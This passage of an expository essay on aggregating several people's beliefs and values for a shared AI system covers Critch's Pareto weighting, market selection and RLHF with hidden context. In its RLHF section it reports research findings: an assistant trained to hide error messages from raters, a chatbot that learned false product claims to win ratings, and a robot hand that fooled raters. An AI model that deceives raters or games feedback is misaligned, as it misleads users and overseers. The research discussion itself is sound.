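Critch and Russell's main example has two principals, Alice and Bob, whose robot is about to receive a cake. The robot can give the whole cake to either of them or give each of them half. For each person, a whole cake is worth 30, half a cake 20 and no cake 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90 per cent sure it will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green.

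Alice and Bob could tell the robot to cut the cake in half whatever its colour, which is worth 20 to each, or to give the whole cake to whoever guessed the colour correctly. Each expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27 from the bet. Both prefer the bet, so under the ex ante Pareto principle the group must prefer it too.

No robot that adds up their utilities with fixed weights will carry out this policy. Suppose the robot sees the cake and then gives Alice's utility a weight of $r$ and Bob's a weight of $1 - r$. The whole cake for Alice scores $30r$, the whole cake for Bob scores $30(1-r)$, and half each scores 20. None of these scores depends on the colour, so whatever the colour, the robot cuts the cake in half if $r$ is between 1/3 and 2/3, gives it all to Alice if $r$ is above 2/3, and gives it all to Bob if $r$ is below 1/3.

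If Alice's weight is exactly 2/3, giving her the whole cake ties with halving it, so the robot could use the colour to break the tie. Bob would still never get more than half, so he could expect at most 20. If her weight is 1/3, Alice is the one who could expect at most 20. Every fixed weight therefore leaves at least one of them expecting less than 27.

### How the weights change

Critch's theorem describes all the policies that no other policy could improve on for everyone. Write $a$ for the system's actions so far and $o$ for its observations so far. With two principals, a policy is Pareto optimal if and only if there are initial weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, zero or more and adding up to one, such that the system always chooses the action $x$ that maximises

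$w_1\,p_1(o \mid a)\,V_1(x) + w_2\,p_2(o \mid a)\,V_2(x).$

Here $p_i(o \mid a)$ is the probability that principal $i$ gave in advance to these observations, assuming the system took these actions. $V_i(x)$ is principal $i$'s expected utility if the system does $x$ now and follows the policy afterwards. It uses principal $i$'s own beliefs, updated on what the system has seen. The same formula works for any number of principals. (If someone's initial weight is zero, the theorem guarantees only that no other policy is strictly better for everyone.)

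Suppose Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 each, and the cake is red. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, giving them half each scores 0.5 × 20 = 10, and giving Bob the whole cake scores 0.05 × 30 = 1.5, so Alice gets the cake. If the cake is green, Bob gets it.

The rule doesn't always lead to a bet. If Alice gave red a probability of 0.6 and Bob gave it 0.4, a red cake would change their weights to 0.3 and 0.2. Giving Alice the whole cake would then score 9 and splitting it equally would score 10, so the robot would split it. Alice and Bob would both agree to this in advance, because each would expect 0.6 × 30 = 18 from the bet, less than they would expect from half the cake.

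The proof relies on the system being able to choose between policies by drawing lots at the start. This means that if two pairs of expected utilities are achievable, every mixture of them is too. The achievable pairs therefore form a convex shape, and each point on its upper edge maximises some weighted sum $w_1V_1 + w_2V_2$ of the principals' expected utilities for the whole policy.

Next, Critch rewrites this sum as the expected utility of a single decision maker who faces a hypothetical problem with a hidden coin. The coin lands heads with probability $w_1$, in which case the world works as Alice believes and the goal is to maximise her utility. Otherwise, Bob's beliefs and utility take the place of Alice's. The expected utility of any policy in this problem is $w_1V_1 + w_2V_2$, so a Pareto optimal policy is the best policy for a decision maker who has not seen the coin.

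After that decision maker observes $o$, their probability of heads is, by Bayes' rule, proportional to $w_1p_1(o \mid a)$ and their probability of tails to $w_2p_2(o \mid a)$. The best action maximises expected utility with these probabilities as weights, which gives the formula.

If Alice and Bob hold the same belief, $p_1(o \mid a)$ and $p_2(o \mid a)$ are always equal. Multiplying both weights by the same factor doesn't change which action is best, so the system can keep using $w_1$ and $w_2$. It then maximises the expected value of $w_1u_1 + w_2u_2$, which is Harsanyi's weighted sum.

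Critch warns that the coin is a fiction. It links facts to values in a way that neither Alice nor Bob accepts, since a red cake isn't evidence that Alice's goals are better. But he suggests that people whose minds worked roughly like this might experience a shift in their goals as discovering the answer to a moral question.

Linear pooling changes people's weights in a similar way. For example, the forecast of a dry summer raised Ada's weight in the group's belief from 0.50 to 0.68. Under Critch's rule, her weight would rise by the same amount, but it would apply to her utilities as well. Unlike a group that averages beliefs and values separately, the system would keep judging Ben's interests by his own belief, so it wouldn't use Ada's better forecasts to help him.

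### A robot on a frozen lake

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, tested the rule in a small simulation. They added a second goal to FrozenLake, a standard test environment in which a robot crosses a grid to reach a goal. Either moves never fail, or each move fails with probability 0.2 and the robot slides onto a neighbouring square when it does. Principal 1 wants the robot to reach goal 1 and is certain that moves never fail. Principal 2 wants it to reach goal 2 and thinks that each move fails with probability 0.2.

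Desai and colleagues computed one policy, using an approximate planning method with 331 sample beliefs, and ran it in both kinds of world. In the world where moves never fail, the robot first headed for goal 2. After eight successful moves in a row, it turned and went to goal 1. In the slippery world, the first move failed. Principal 1 had given a failure zero probability, so Principal 1's weight fell to zero and the robot went to goal 2.

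The switch after eight moves shows how little evidence can decide who gets the robot. Principal 1 gave each success a probability of 1 and principal 2 gave it 0.8, so each success multiplied the ratio of principal 1's weight to principal 2's by 1.25, and eight successes multiplied it by about 6. But even by principal 2's estimate, eight successes in a row had a probability of 0.8⁸, or about one in six. Principal 2 could therefore reasonably attribute losing the robot to bad luck.

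Desai and colleagues also examined when the losing principal would be tempted to stop cooperating. At each point in the two runs, they simulated 100 continuations in the world the loser believed in and averaged the rewards. Principal 2 thought the robot had a good chance of reaching goal 2 until it turned, and then the estimate dropped sharply. Principal 1 knew after the first slip that the robot would never reach goal 1.

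The experiment illustrates the theorem but does not test whether the rule is useful. In the conference's published reviews of the paper (NIPS, 2018), one reviewer asked for more experiments, in settings where the robot can't see everything. Another objected to the term "reinforcement learning", because the robot receives both principals' models in advance and calculates what to do instead of learning from rewards. As of 2026, it is hard to find a published test of the rule on a larger problem or with real people as principals.

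### Losing influence over everything else

Critch and Russell compare the rule to a bet on trivia. Neither Alice nor Bob would base an important decision on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. But if they bet $100 on it, whoever holds the money needs to know his birth year to decide whom to pay. The rule treats everything the system observes as settling a bet like this, and the stake is influence over all the system's later decisions.

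A small disagreement about something unimportant can be enough to take away nearly all of a person's influence. Suppose Ada and Ben share a household robot that sees whether the morning bus is late. Ada thinks the chance is 0.6 each day, whatever happened before, and Ben thinks it is 0.5. Over a year, the bus is late on 219 days and punctual on 146, which is 60 per cent of the time. Each late bus multiplies the ratio of Ada's weight to Ben's by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each punctual one multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. If they started with equal weights, the ratio after a year is

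$1.2^{219} \times 0.8^{146} \approx 1550.$

Ben now has less than 0.1% of the weight in every decision the robot makes, including how it looks after his elderly mother. Nothing about the buses suggests that Ada understands his mother's needs better than he does.

Ben would lose much less influence if he learned from experience. If he started out thinking that every frequency of late buses was equally likely and updated as the year went on, the ratio would be only about 16 to 1. He would still lose some influence, because he would spend the first weeks learning what Ada already believed. The rule therefore reduces a principal's weight severely for stubbornness and mildly for uncertainty. A principal who is certain of something and turns out to be wrong permanently loses all influence, as in the slippery world, because no later observation can raise a weight of zero.

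Ada and Ben could protect some decisions by fixing their weights for those decisions in advance. If this ever changed what the robot did, though, the policy would no longer be Pareto optimal. Both would expect to do better under some policy without the protection, since each expects the buses to prove the other wrong. One of the reviewers at NIPS doubted that people would insist on Pareto optimality in this situation, because they often choose a fairer arrangement instead. That seems right for a family or a pair of countries, who would worry about being left with no say at all. (One could include this worry in their utility functions, but the utilities would then describe how people feel about having influence as well as what they want the system to achieve.)

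Whoever loses a bet also has a reason to break the agreement. Before the cake arrives, Bob values the bet at 27. Once the robot sees a red cake, the bet is worth nothing to him, while half the cake would be worth 20. Critch and Russell acknowledge that their approach could make negotiations more successful only if principals remain willing to honor a contract after its bets are settled. A couple could switch off their robot, and a country could seize a shared system or build its own.

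Smaller stakes would make the agreement easier to keep. Suppose the robot could also give three quarters of the cake, worth 26, to whoever guessed right and a quarter, worth 11, to the other. Each person would expect 0.9 × 26 + 0.1 × 11 = 24.5. This is less than 27 but still more than 20, and the loser would give up a quarter of the cake by walking away.

Principals might also interfere with what the system observes. For example, Alice could dye the cake red. Critch and Russell note that principals usually continue to exist in the environment where their system acts, and leave it to future work to model the control they still have over it.

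### Bargaining and misreported beliefs

The theorem does not say what the initial weights should be. Telling the robot to give Alice the whole cake every time is also Pareto optimal, because any change would make her worse off. Critch himself says that Pareto optimality is not enough, since no country would accept a policy like this. The cake example has five Pareto optimal policies, not counting lotteries between them:

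| Alice's initial weight | If red | If green | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.95 | all to Alice | all to Alice | 30 | 0 |
| 0.82 to 0.95 | all to Alice | half each | 29 | 18 |
| 0.18 to 0.82 | all to Alice | all to Bob | 27 | 27 |
| 0.05 to 0.18 | half each | all to Bob | 18 | 29 |
| below 0.05 | all to Bob | all to Bob | 0 | 30 |

What people will accept depends on what they could get without an agreement. If Bob could get something worth 20 by himself, he would refuse the second policy. Choosing the weights doesn't always determine which policy the robot follows. When Alice's weight is 9/11, the formula ranks the second and third policies equally, so the robot might follow the second, which Bob would refuse. Critch suggests changing the utility functions very slightly to remove such ties.

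The theorem also assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs and have finished learning from each other, so only persistent disagreements remain. If Alice knew that Bob had seen evidence she hadn't, she might offer him a larger initial weight in exchange for that evidence. Critch leaves open how principals could make such trades in practice.

If the robot has to ask people what they believe, they may lie. The cake example shows that the rule does not remove this problem, although a NIPS reviewer thought it did because it rewards people for supplying a model that explains the observations well. Suppose the initial weights are equal and Alice tells the truth, but Bob says that he gives red a probability of 0.46. If the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.23. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 13.5 and giving each person half scores 13.6, so Bob gets half.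 If the cake is green, he still gets all of it. By his real belief, he now expects 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 30 = 29, instead of the 27 he would expect if he told the truth.

Alice can do the same by saying that she gives red a probability of 0.54. The table shows what they expect by their real beliefs, with Alice's number first:

| | Bob tells the truth | Bob says 0.46 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice tells the truth | 27, 27 | 18, 29 |
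| Alice says 0.54 | 29, 18 | 20, 20 |

Each person does better by pretending to be less sure, whatever the other does. But if both pretend, the robot always cuts the cake in half and the gain from the bet disappears, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. A principal shouldn't want to report a wildly inaccurate belief, but one who knows the other's belief can gain by moving their report toward it. Critch expected such problems, and thought people might also exaggerate how well they could do without an agreement. He recommends the economic literature on designing rules that make honesty worthwhile, but his theorem does not supply such a rule.

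### A gain that exists only in advance

Alice and Bob each expect to gain from their bet, but it doesn't produce any more cake. Taking half each gives them a total utility of 40, while the bet gives them 30 whatever the colour. The bet fails the no-betting test because no single belief about the colour would make both of them prefer it to half each.

Anyone who thinks Hugo and Felix's agreement is a poor reason to hold their duel should therefore be suspicious of this policy too. A planner who counts Alice and Bob equally would cut the cake in half, whether the planner averaged their beliefs or adopted either person's.

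The best reply is that Critch is asking a different question, namely what principals would sign, and people decide whether to sign based on what they expect at the time. He argues that if they don't expect enough from a shared system, nobody will build it, so it makes no difference whose values it ought to serve. This argument is strong when the alternative is a dangerous race. Both countries might be better off avoiding the race under any belief, so the agreement as a whole would bring a real gain, and the bets would only make it easier to accept.

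The case for these policies is much weaker when people would cooperate anyway. A couple who would have shared the robot on equal terms gain nothing from the bets except the expectation of winning them, and at least one of them will be disappointed. The case is weaker still when people make the agreement on behalf of others. If two governments stake their citizens' influence on a forecast, many of the citizens who lose influence will never have made that forecast.

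### Markets that reward accurate traders

In Starr's grain market, Ada and Ben signed contracts that gave 80 of next year's 100 sacks to whoever had predicted the weather. Critch's rule with equal initial weights produces the same division. When utilities are logarithmic, each person's share of the grain equals their share of the weight, and after a dry summer the weights are in the ratio 0.8 to 0.2.

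Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, explain why markets work this way. If traders can buy contracts on every possible event, a competitive market leads to a Pareto optimal outcome, which maximises a weighted sum of the traders' expected utilities. After any history of events, the weight on a trader's utility is a fixed number times the probability the trader gave to that history, times a factor for how much the trader discounts the future. Apart from the discounting factor, these are Critch's weights. In a simple case with logarithmic utilities and equal discounting, the ratio of two traders' wealth changes by Bayes' rule. The market price of a contract that pays 1 if an event occurs is then the wealth-weighted average of the traders' probabilities, which is linear pooling.

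Economists have long suspected that accurate traders would end up owning such a market. Blume and Easley (1992) found that inaccurate traders can survive when traders follow fixed rules for saving and investing. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, studied traders who maximise expected utility instead. He found that if traders are equally patient and some have correct beliefs, only those with correct beliefs survive in the long run. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this to every Pareto optimal outcome in economies whose total resources stay within fixed limits. In these outcomes, who survives depends only on people's beliefs and patience, not on their attitudes to risk.

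Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, give an intuitive reason. Suppose two traders are certain of different frequencies for some repeated event, such as a late bus. Each thinks that almost all the endless sequences the other considers possible have no chance of happening, so each sells everything they would own in those sequences to get more in the ones they believe in. If one of them is right about the frequency, the other will have sold everything they would own in the sequence that actually occurs.

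When events are independent, Blume and Easley calculate a *survival index* for each trader:

$\log \beta_i - \sum_s \rho(s)\log\dfrac{\rho(s)}{p_i(s)},$

where $\beta_i$ is the trader's discount factor, which is higher for more patient people, and $\rho(s)$ is the true probability of event $s$ in each period. The sum, known as relative entropy, measures how far the trader's belief is from the truth. Any trader whose index is below the highest one loses everything in the long run.

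In the bus example, Ada's belief is correct, so her sum is zero, and Ben's is about 0.02. If they are equally patient, Ada ends up with everything. But if her discount factor is 0.95 per period and Ben's is 0.98, his index is about 0.01 higher than hers. Ben then ends up with everything, even though his belief is wrong, because he saves more than she does.

Among equally patient traders who all learn by standard Bayesian updating, those who have to estimate more unknown quantities learn more slowly, and this alone can eventually drive them out of the market. This would happen to the Ben who began by treating every frequency as possible, even though his estimate keeps getting closer to the truth.

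These results hold only under demanding conditions. If traders can't bet on every event, an inaccurate trader can win. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, two traders save by buying an asset that doubles their money each period. One knows this, and the other wrongly believes that it triples. The optimist saves more, and the accurate trader can't bet against the mistake because no other asset is available. They start with equal wealth, but by the tenth period the accurate trader has only about 2.5 per cent of the total. In a working paper, Kogan, Ross and colleagues find that accurate traders win if either total resources or people's relative aversion to risk is bounded, but that the result can't be extended much further.

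*The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* points out that even when a market selects the most accurate trader, it loses the benefit of averaging people with opposite biases. Suppose the bus is late half the time, and Ada puts the probability at 0.60 while Ben puts it at 0.39. Ada is slightly closer to the truth by the measure in the survival index, so she ends up with all the wealth and the market price settles at 0.60. An equal average of their beliefs would have been 0.495, which is almost exactly right. A jointly owned AI system that follows Critch's rule would lose this benefit too, because it would end up serving only Ada.

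The comparison with markets suggests that full bet-settling is harsher than anything people normally agree to. In Blume and Easley's model, traders can sell all their future income in the events they consider unlikely. Real people usually can't sell their future wages this way, and someone who loses all their savings on a bad forecast keeps their wages and their vote. The principals of a shared AI system would have no such protection unless they wrote it into the policy, which would mean giving up some of what each expected to win.

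## What people's choices reveal to an AI system that learns from them

Critch's theorem assumes that the system starts with a description of each principal's beliefs and utilities. Most AI systems that learn from people have no such description. Chatbot developers show *raters*, the people who judge the chatbot's answers, two replies to the same question and ask which is better. They then fit a *reward model*, a program that scores replies, to the raters' choices and train the chatbot to produce replies with high scores. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

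Two raters can choose different replies because they want different things or because they disagree about what effects the advice will have. The reward model receives only their choices, not the reasons for them.

### From comparisons to scores

Developers usually assume that raters choose according to the *Bradley–Terry model*. If replies $a$ and $b$ have utilities $u(a)$ and $u(b)$, the rater picks $a$ with probability

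$\dfrac{e^{u(a)}}{e^{u(a)} + e^{u(b)}}.$

The probability that a rater picks $a$ over $b$ depends only on the difference between their utilities. If the utilities are equal, the rater picks each reply half the time. If $a$'s utility is higher by 1, the rater picks it 73 per cent of the time, and if it is higher by 3, 95 per cent. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the choices in the data most probable. If raters picked $a$ over $b$ in 95 per cent of comparisons, the fitted score for $a$ is about 3 higher than the score for $b$.

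Suppose a medical chatbot can recommend a treatment or no treatment, and all raters assign a value of 0 to the no-treatment option. In population V, the raters have different values but the same belief. In population B, they have the same values but different beliefs.

| | Value of success and failure | Belief in success | Expected value of treatment | After a forecast of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
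| V, first half | +10 and −4 | 0.5 | +3 | +4.4 |
| V, second half | +4 and −10 | 0.5 | −3 | −1.6 |
| B, first half | +10 and −10 | 0.65 | +3 | +2 |
| B, second half | +10 and −10 | 0.35 | −3 | +2 |

Before the forecast, half the raters in each population choose the treatment 95 per cent of the time and the other half 5 per cent of the time. The two populations therefore produce the same data, and the reward model scores treatment and no treatment equally in both. Recording who gave which answer doesn't help, because fitting a separate model to each rater would give scores of +3 and −3 in both populations.

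Then a forecast that everyone trusts puts the chance of success at 0.6. V stays divided, but everyone in B now wants the treatment. A reward model fitted before the forecast would still predict an even split in B, because its scores include the raters' old expectations.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) gave an early general analysis of such problems in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They call anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's inputs *hidden context*. A rater's beliefs, income and instructions all fit this definition. They proved that, with hidden context, the fitted scores rank replies by their *Borda count*, the average probability that a rater prefers a reply to the alternatives.

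This can differ from a ranking by average utility. In one of their examples, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users are well off. Suppose that information about a grant for poor students lowers the utility of 80 well-off users by 1 unit each, because it wastes their time, and raises the utility of 20 poorer users by 20 units each. The average gain is 3.2 units, but 80 per cent of users would rather not see the information, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone, however many there are.

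Their remedy is a reward model that gives each reply a range of scores instead of one. They tested it on a public dataset in which some raters had judged how helpful replies were and others how harmless. When they trained a separate version of the model on each kind of judgement, differences between replies explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores for helpfulness and 77 per cent for harmlessness. When they combined the data without labelling which judgements were which, this fell to 53 per cent. The method can therefore detect that the data leave out something that affects the ratings. But it couldn't tell V from B, since half the raters are at +3 and half at −3 in both.

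### Scores that contain predictions

In the treatment example, raters clearly have to predict something, because the result of the chatbot's advice is uncertain. They also have to predict when they watch what a system does and judge each step. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe an assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them but believe they are good for her. In the first case the assistant should cook more vegetables, and in the second it should look for healthier ice cream.

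The standard method of learning a reward model from raters' comparisons can provably confuse differences in goals with differences in beliefs completely. Suppose raters compare single steps from the same starting position, and judge each step by how well they expect things to go after it. With unlimited data that connects all the positions, the fitted scores equal the raters' expectations of future reward, plus a constant. Two raters with the same goal but different beliefs would therefore produce different reward models.

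Mixing the two even slightly can do a lot of damage. In a version of Marklund and colleagues' example with numbers, a system waits 100 steps on average before it can carry out an unpleasant preparatory step, worth −1, which leads to a prize worth 20. Then it has to wait again. Going for the prize earns 19 units every 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step. If the raters' approval of the preparation leads the reward model to score it at +1, going for the prize scores 21 / 102, or about 0.21 per step, while repeating the preparation forever scores 1 per step. The system therefore never collects the prize, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible. The theorem covers only this simple kind of environment. Marklund and colleagues expect the problem in more complex ones where the prize is rare and the preparation is easy to repeat, but they leave a general proof to later work.

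Raters' beliefs about the system they are training also affect their choices. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long detour. The short road is better if the car will drive perfectly after training, and the detour is better if it won't. Two raters who both want a quick and safe journey could therefore choose different roads if they disagree about how well the car will drive. In an experiment reported in the paper, priming changed human raters' beliefs about a system's abilities, and their preferences changed by a statistically significant amount, though significance alone doesn't show that the effect is large.

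They also argue that raters should ideally judge each road by how well the car could drive after the best training their answers could provide, instead of imagining a perfect driver. In simulations, beliefs close to this ideal usually led to the best results. But raters would need to know a lot about the training method to hold such beliefs.

### Asking raters for probabilities

The most direct way to separate beliefs from values is to ask raters how likely they think success is. In the treatment example, this distinguishes V from B because everyone in V answers 0.5, while the raters in B answer 0.65 or 0.35.

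It still doesn't reveal the raters' values. Take a rater who reports a belief of 0.65 and whose choices show that the treatment is worth 3 to them. If success is worth $s$ and failure is worth $f$, then

$0.65s + 0.35f = 3.$

Values of +10 and −10 satisfy this equation, but so do +3 and +3, which would describe someone who likes the treatment whether or not it works. A second choice, made with a different belief, gives a second equation. After the forecast, the same rater values the treatment at 2, so $0.6s + 0.4f = 2$. Only +10 and −10 satisfy both equations.

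The calculation is sensitive to small errors when the two beliefs are close together. If the rater had rounded 0.65 up to 0.7, the equations would give +6 and −4. A system that relied on these answers would infer that the rater disliked failure less than they liked success.

A similar problem arises when raters see only part of what a system does. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages from a rater who reads only a log. Suppose a failure that the rater sees is worth −5, a hidden failure −6, and leaving the computer alone 0. A rater who sees no message may think there is a 10 per cent chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 90 per cent chance that it did nothing. The rater then values the empty log at −0.6, well above the −5 for a visible error message, so standard training on this feedback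 teaches the assistant to hide its errors.

Lang and colleagues then assume that the designers know exactly what the rater believes after seeing each log. Even so, the feedback reveals only averages. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant had switched off error messages, so a rater who thinks these two cases equally likely would give the same feedback whether they value them at 6 and 4 or at 4 and 6. More generally, the system can't detect a change in the rater's values if, for every possible log, the change averages out to zero under the rater's beliefs. Sometimes no such change is possible. The feedback then determines the values up to a constant, and small enough errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

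One experiment compared a standard reward model with one that took the rater's beliefs into account, using a simulated rater and two simple installation tasks. In three of four tests, only the second model led to the best behaviour. In the fourth, both led the assistant to hide errors, because the feedback wasn't enough to determine whether the rater minded.

Nobody could write down a person's beliefs about every possible sequence of events on a computer, so *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes beliefs in terms of the few features a rater cares about. The paper recalls an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes it only hovered in front of the ball, but raters watching a video thought it had succeeded. If the designers know that the raters made this mistake, they can attribute the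 approval to grasping rather than hovering.

Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the rater's beliefs about different observations vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. In the treatment example, the features are success and failure, and the beliefs 0.65 and 0.6 are enough because they give two independent equations. For real tasks, they suggest using a large AI model to represent what raters believe. This proposal is still theoretical, and any inference about people's values would depend on how well that model represents their beliefs.

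### Comparing outcomes instead of plans

Raters don't need to predict anything if the question already says what happens. One could ask them to compare no treatment with a treatment that succeeds, and then with one that fails. This may show only that everyone likes success and dislikes failure, which is true in both populations. To learn how strongly they feel, one can use lotteries, as von Neumann and Morgenstern did, and ask raters whether they would take the treatment at various stated odds. The first half of V would accept it if the chance of success were above 29 per cent (4/14), and the second half only if it were above 71 per cent (10/14). Everyone in B would accept it above 50 per cent. This works only if raters believe the stated odds, and someone who distrusts the doctors may read "60 per cent" but assume the real chance is 40 per cent.

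Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, developed a method for cases where the question says what happens for a while but not what follows. A rater compares two short stretches of a system's behaviour. Their model scores each stretch by

$\text{reward during the stretch} + V(\text{final position}),$

where $V$ is how much future reward the rater expects from that position. The learning program estimates the rewards and $V$ separately. It doesn't need to assume that $V$ is accurate, so mistaken beliefs don't distort the estimated goal.

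They tested this on two simulated people who want a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One knows the walls are solid. The other believes the robot can go through a wall and come out on the opposite side of the grid, so thinks every corner is close to the goal. The two make different choices, but the program recovered the same goal from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. It learned faster when both stretches in a comparison ended in the same position, because $V$ is then the same for both and cancels out.

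This is good evidence that the method works when people choose exactly as the model assumes, but real raters might not. Also, 15,000 comparisons is a lot for a grid with 25 squares. The method also relies on raters seeing correctly what happened during the stretch.

A related approach collects feedback after people have seen the results. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two shopping chatbots, one on ratings based on the conversation alone and the other on ratings given after a simulated outcome. During training, a larger language model simulated both the raters and the outcomes. The chatbots then advised 200 human participants in ten shopping scenarios. Participants decided whether to buy, rated the chatbot from 1 to 5, found out whether their purchase met their needs, and rated the chatbot again.

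| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots got nearly the same first rating, yet people who followed the first chatbot's advice did much worse. Liang and colleagues found that this chatbot had learned to make false claims about products, which raised people's expectations and so their ratings. Reward models can therefore record people's mistaken beliefs, and training a chatbot on their scores can also lead it to create such beliefs.

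Simulating outcomes removes this incentive, since the chatbot's claims don't affect the results. But the simulator's probabilities then replace the raters' own, which makes it a dictator over beliefs when the group disagrees about the facts. If the treatment succeeded in 60 per cent of simulations, raters in B would find it worth 2 on average. If it succeeded in 40 per cent, they would find it worth −2. Relying on the simulator is reasonable if it predicts better than the raters do, but someone should check that before using it.

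### Giving raters the same information

Another method, suggested by the forecast in the treatment example, is to tell raters the same facts before they choose. If their choices then converge, they disagreed about facts, and if the same gap remains, they disagreed about values. Raters don't have to report probabilities, but they do have to respond to the information in the same way. As the discussion of priors showed, people can share all their evidence and still hold different beliefs.

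There is some evidence that correcting people's beliefs changes what they say they want. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) cites earlier research by its authors on students whose preferences about their education rested partly on inaccurate folk theories. Correcting these beliefs changed the preferences. The paper proposes that an AI system should at least not increase the factual errors that shape its users' preferences. This would rule out convincing everyone that the treatment has a 90 per cent chance of success, which would be an easy way to please population B.

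### When the stakes depend on what happens

Economists often distrust what people say they believe and look at how those people bet instead. A rater who gives success a probability of 0.65 should be willing to pay up to 65 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the treatment succeeds. But as with bets on Hugo's duel, we can infer the rater's probability from that price only if a dollar is worth the same to the rater whether or not the treatment succeeds.

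*Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) explains why a person's bets can misrepresent her beliefs when the value she places on money depends on the outcome. A man is completely paralysed, and his wife thinks he has a 10 per cent chance of recovering within a year. Suppose money would be worth three times as much to her if he recovered, because they could spend it together. A dollar that she receives only if he recovers then has a weight of 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 in her decisions, and a dollar that she receives only if he doesn't has a weight of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The ratio is 1 to 3, so she bets exactly like someone who values money equally in both cases and thinks he has a 25 per cent chance of recovering.

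More bets wouldn't help, because one can always raise a state's probability and lower all the utilities in that state to compensate, as with Hugo's wish to fight. Paying people for accurate forecasts has the same flaw. Under the *Brier score*, which penalises the squared distance between a forecast and the outcome, the wife would expect to do best by reporting 25 per cent.

This is the *identification problem*, and Savage's theorem doesn't solve it, because the theorem assumes that utilities don't depend on the state. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021), an earlier version of Tsakas's paper, points out that a person's choices can show that a description with such utilities fits them, but not that it is the true one. *Belief identification by proxy* (2023) concludes that when we need someone's actual belief, it is reasonable to assume such utilities only if we are confident that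 the person has no stake in which state occurs. Raters of medical or political advice often have a stake.

Savage admitted in a letter to Aumann that the problem was serious, but he was willing to live with it until someone found something better. Tsakas's solution is to ask for bets on a second question in which the person has no stake once the first is settled. Suppose the husband is in a drug trial and has a 50 per cent chance of receiving a placebo. Once his wife knows whether he has recovered, she won't care whether he took the drug or the placebo, so a dollar is worth the same to her either way. One can therefore use her bets to learn how likely she thinks it is that he took the placebo, first supposing that he recovers and then supposing that he doesn't.

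Say that her answers are 25 per cent and 56.25 per cent. Her overall probability for the placebo must be 50 per cent, so if $R$ is her probability that he recovers,

$0.25R + 0.5625(1 - R) = 0.5,$

which gives $R = 0.2$. By Bayes' rule, her probability that he recovers if he took the placebo is 0.25 × 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.1. Since a placebo does nothing, this is also what she thought before she heard of the trial.

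When there is no trial, Tsakas suggests telling the person being asked about a prediction from someone who has a known chance of being a charlatan. The method is clever and quite general, but it requires careful conditional judgements, so a developer who collects millions of quick comparisons could use it on a small sample of raters at most.

### How much disagreement is factual

The treatment example suggests a way to measure how much of a disagreement is factual. Before the forecast, the two halves of each population are 6 units apart. After it, the gap is still 6 in V but 0 in B, so the disagreement was entirely factual in B and not at all factual in V. A study could ask real raters for their probabilities, give them all the same credible forecast, and see how much of the gap between them remained.

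Published results of this kind are hard to find, either for people who rate AI systems or for citizens. Research on raters has mostly studied other distinctions. *Hidden Consensus* (2026), a review of work on disagreement between raters, lists ambiguous wording, subjective interpretation and differing values as sources of disagreement other than error, but not different expectations about what will happen. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) notes that some answers may express a weak preference that depends on context, or no preference. A study would have to distinguish such answers from those that reflect beliefs or values, for example by asking the same question twice.

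Work on climate policy comes closer but answers different questions. *Divergent Perspectives on Expert Disagreement* (2018) surveyed climate scientists, climate policy experts, undergraduates and alumni, among others. The climate experts agreed more strongly than the educated non-experts that disagreement within climate science was about what policies to recommend rather than the science itself. This measures people's beliefs about what experts disagree about, and those beliefs may be wrong. *Key predictors for climate policy support and political mobilization* (2023) used both beliefs and preferences to predict support for climate policies. Participants compared two packages of policies in each of four rounds, and separate survey questions measured the other predictors. This design can show which beliefs go with support. But people may adopt beliefs that suit the policies they already favour,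 so the design can't show how far people would agree if they held the same beliefs.

Measured beliefs can also exaggerate factual disagreement. Tsakas notes that researchers often compare what Democrats and Republicans expect from an election. If both sides believe the race is even, but each would enjoy money more if their own party won, they will bet as if they disagreed about who will win.

A study that examined only the comparisons on which raters disagree would miss cases where raters disagree about the facts but make the same choice. The two camps in Mongin's bridge example expect opposite effects, but both would choose the bridge in every comparison. A reward model would score the bridge as highly as if everyone wanted it for the same reason.

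## Choosing a rule for an AI system that acts for many people

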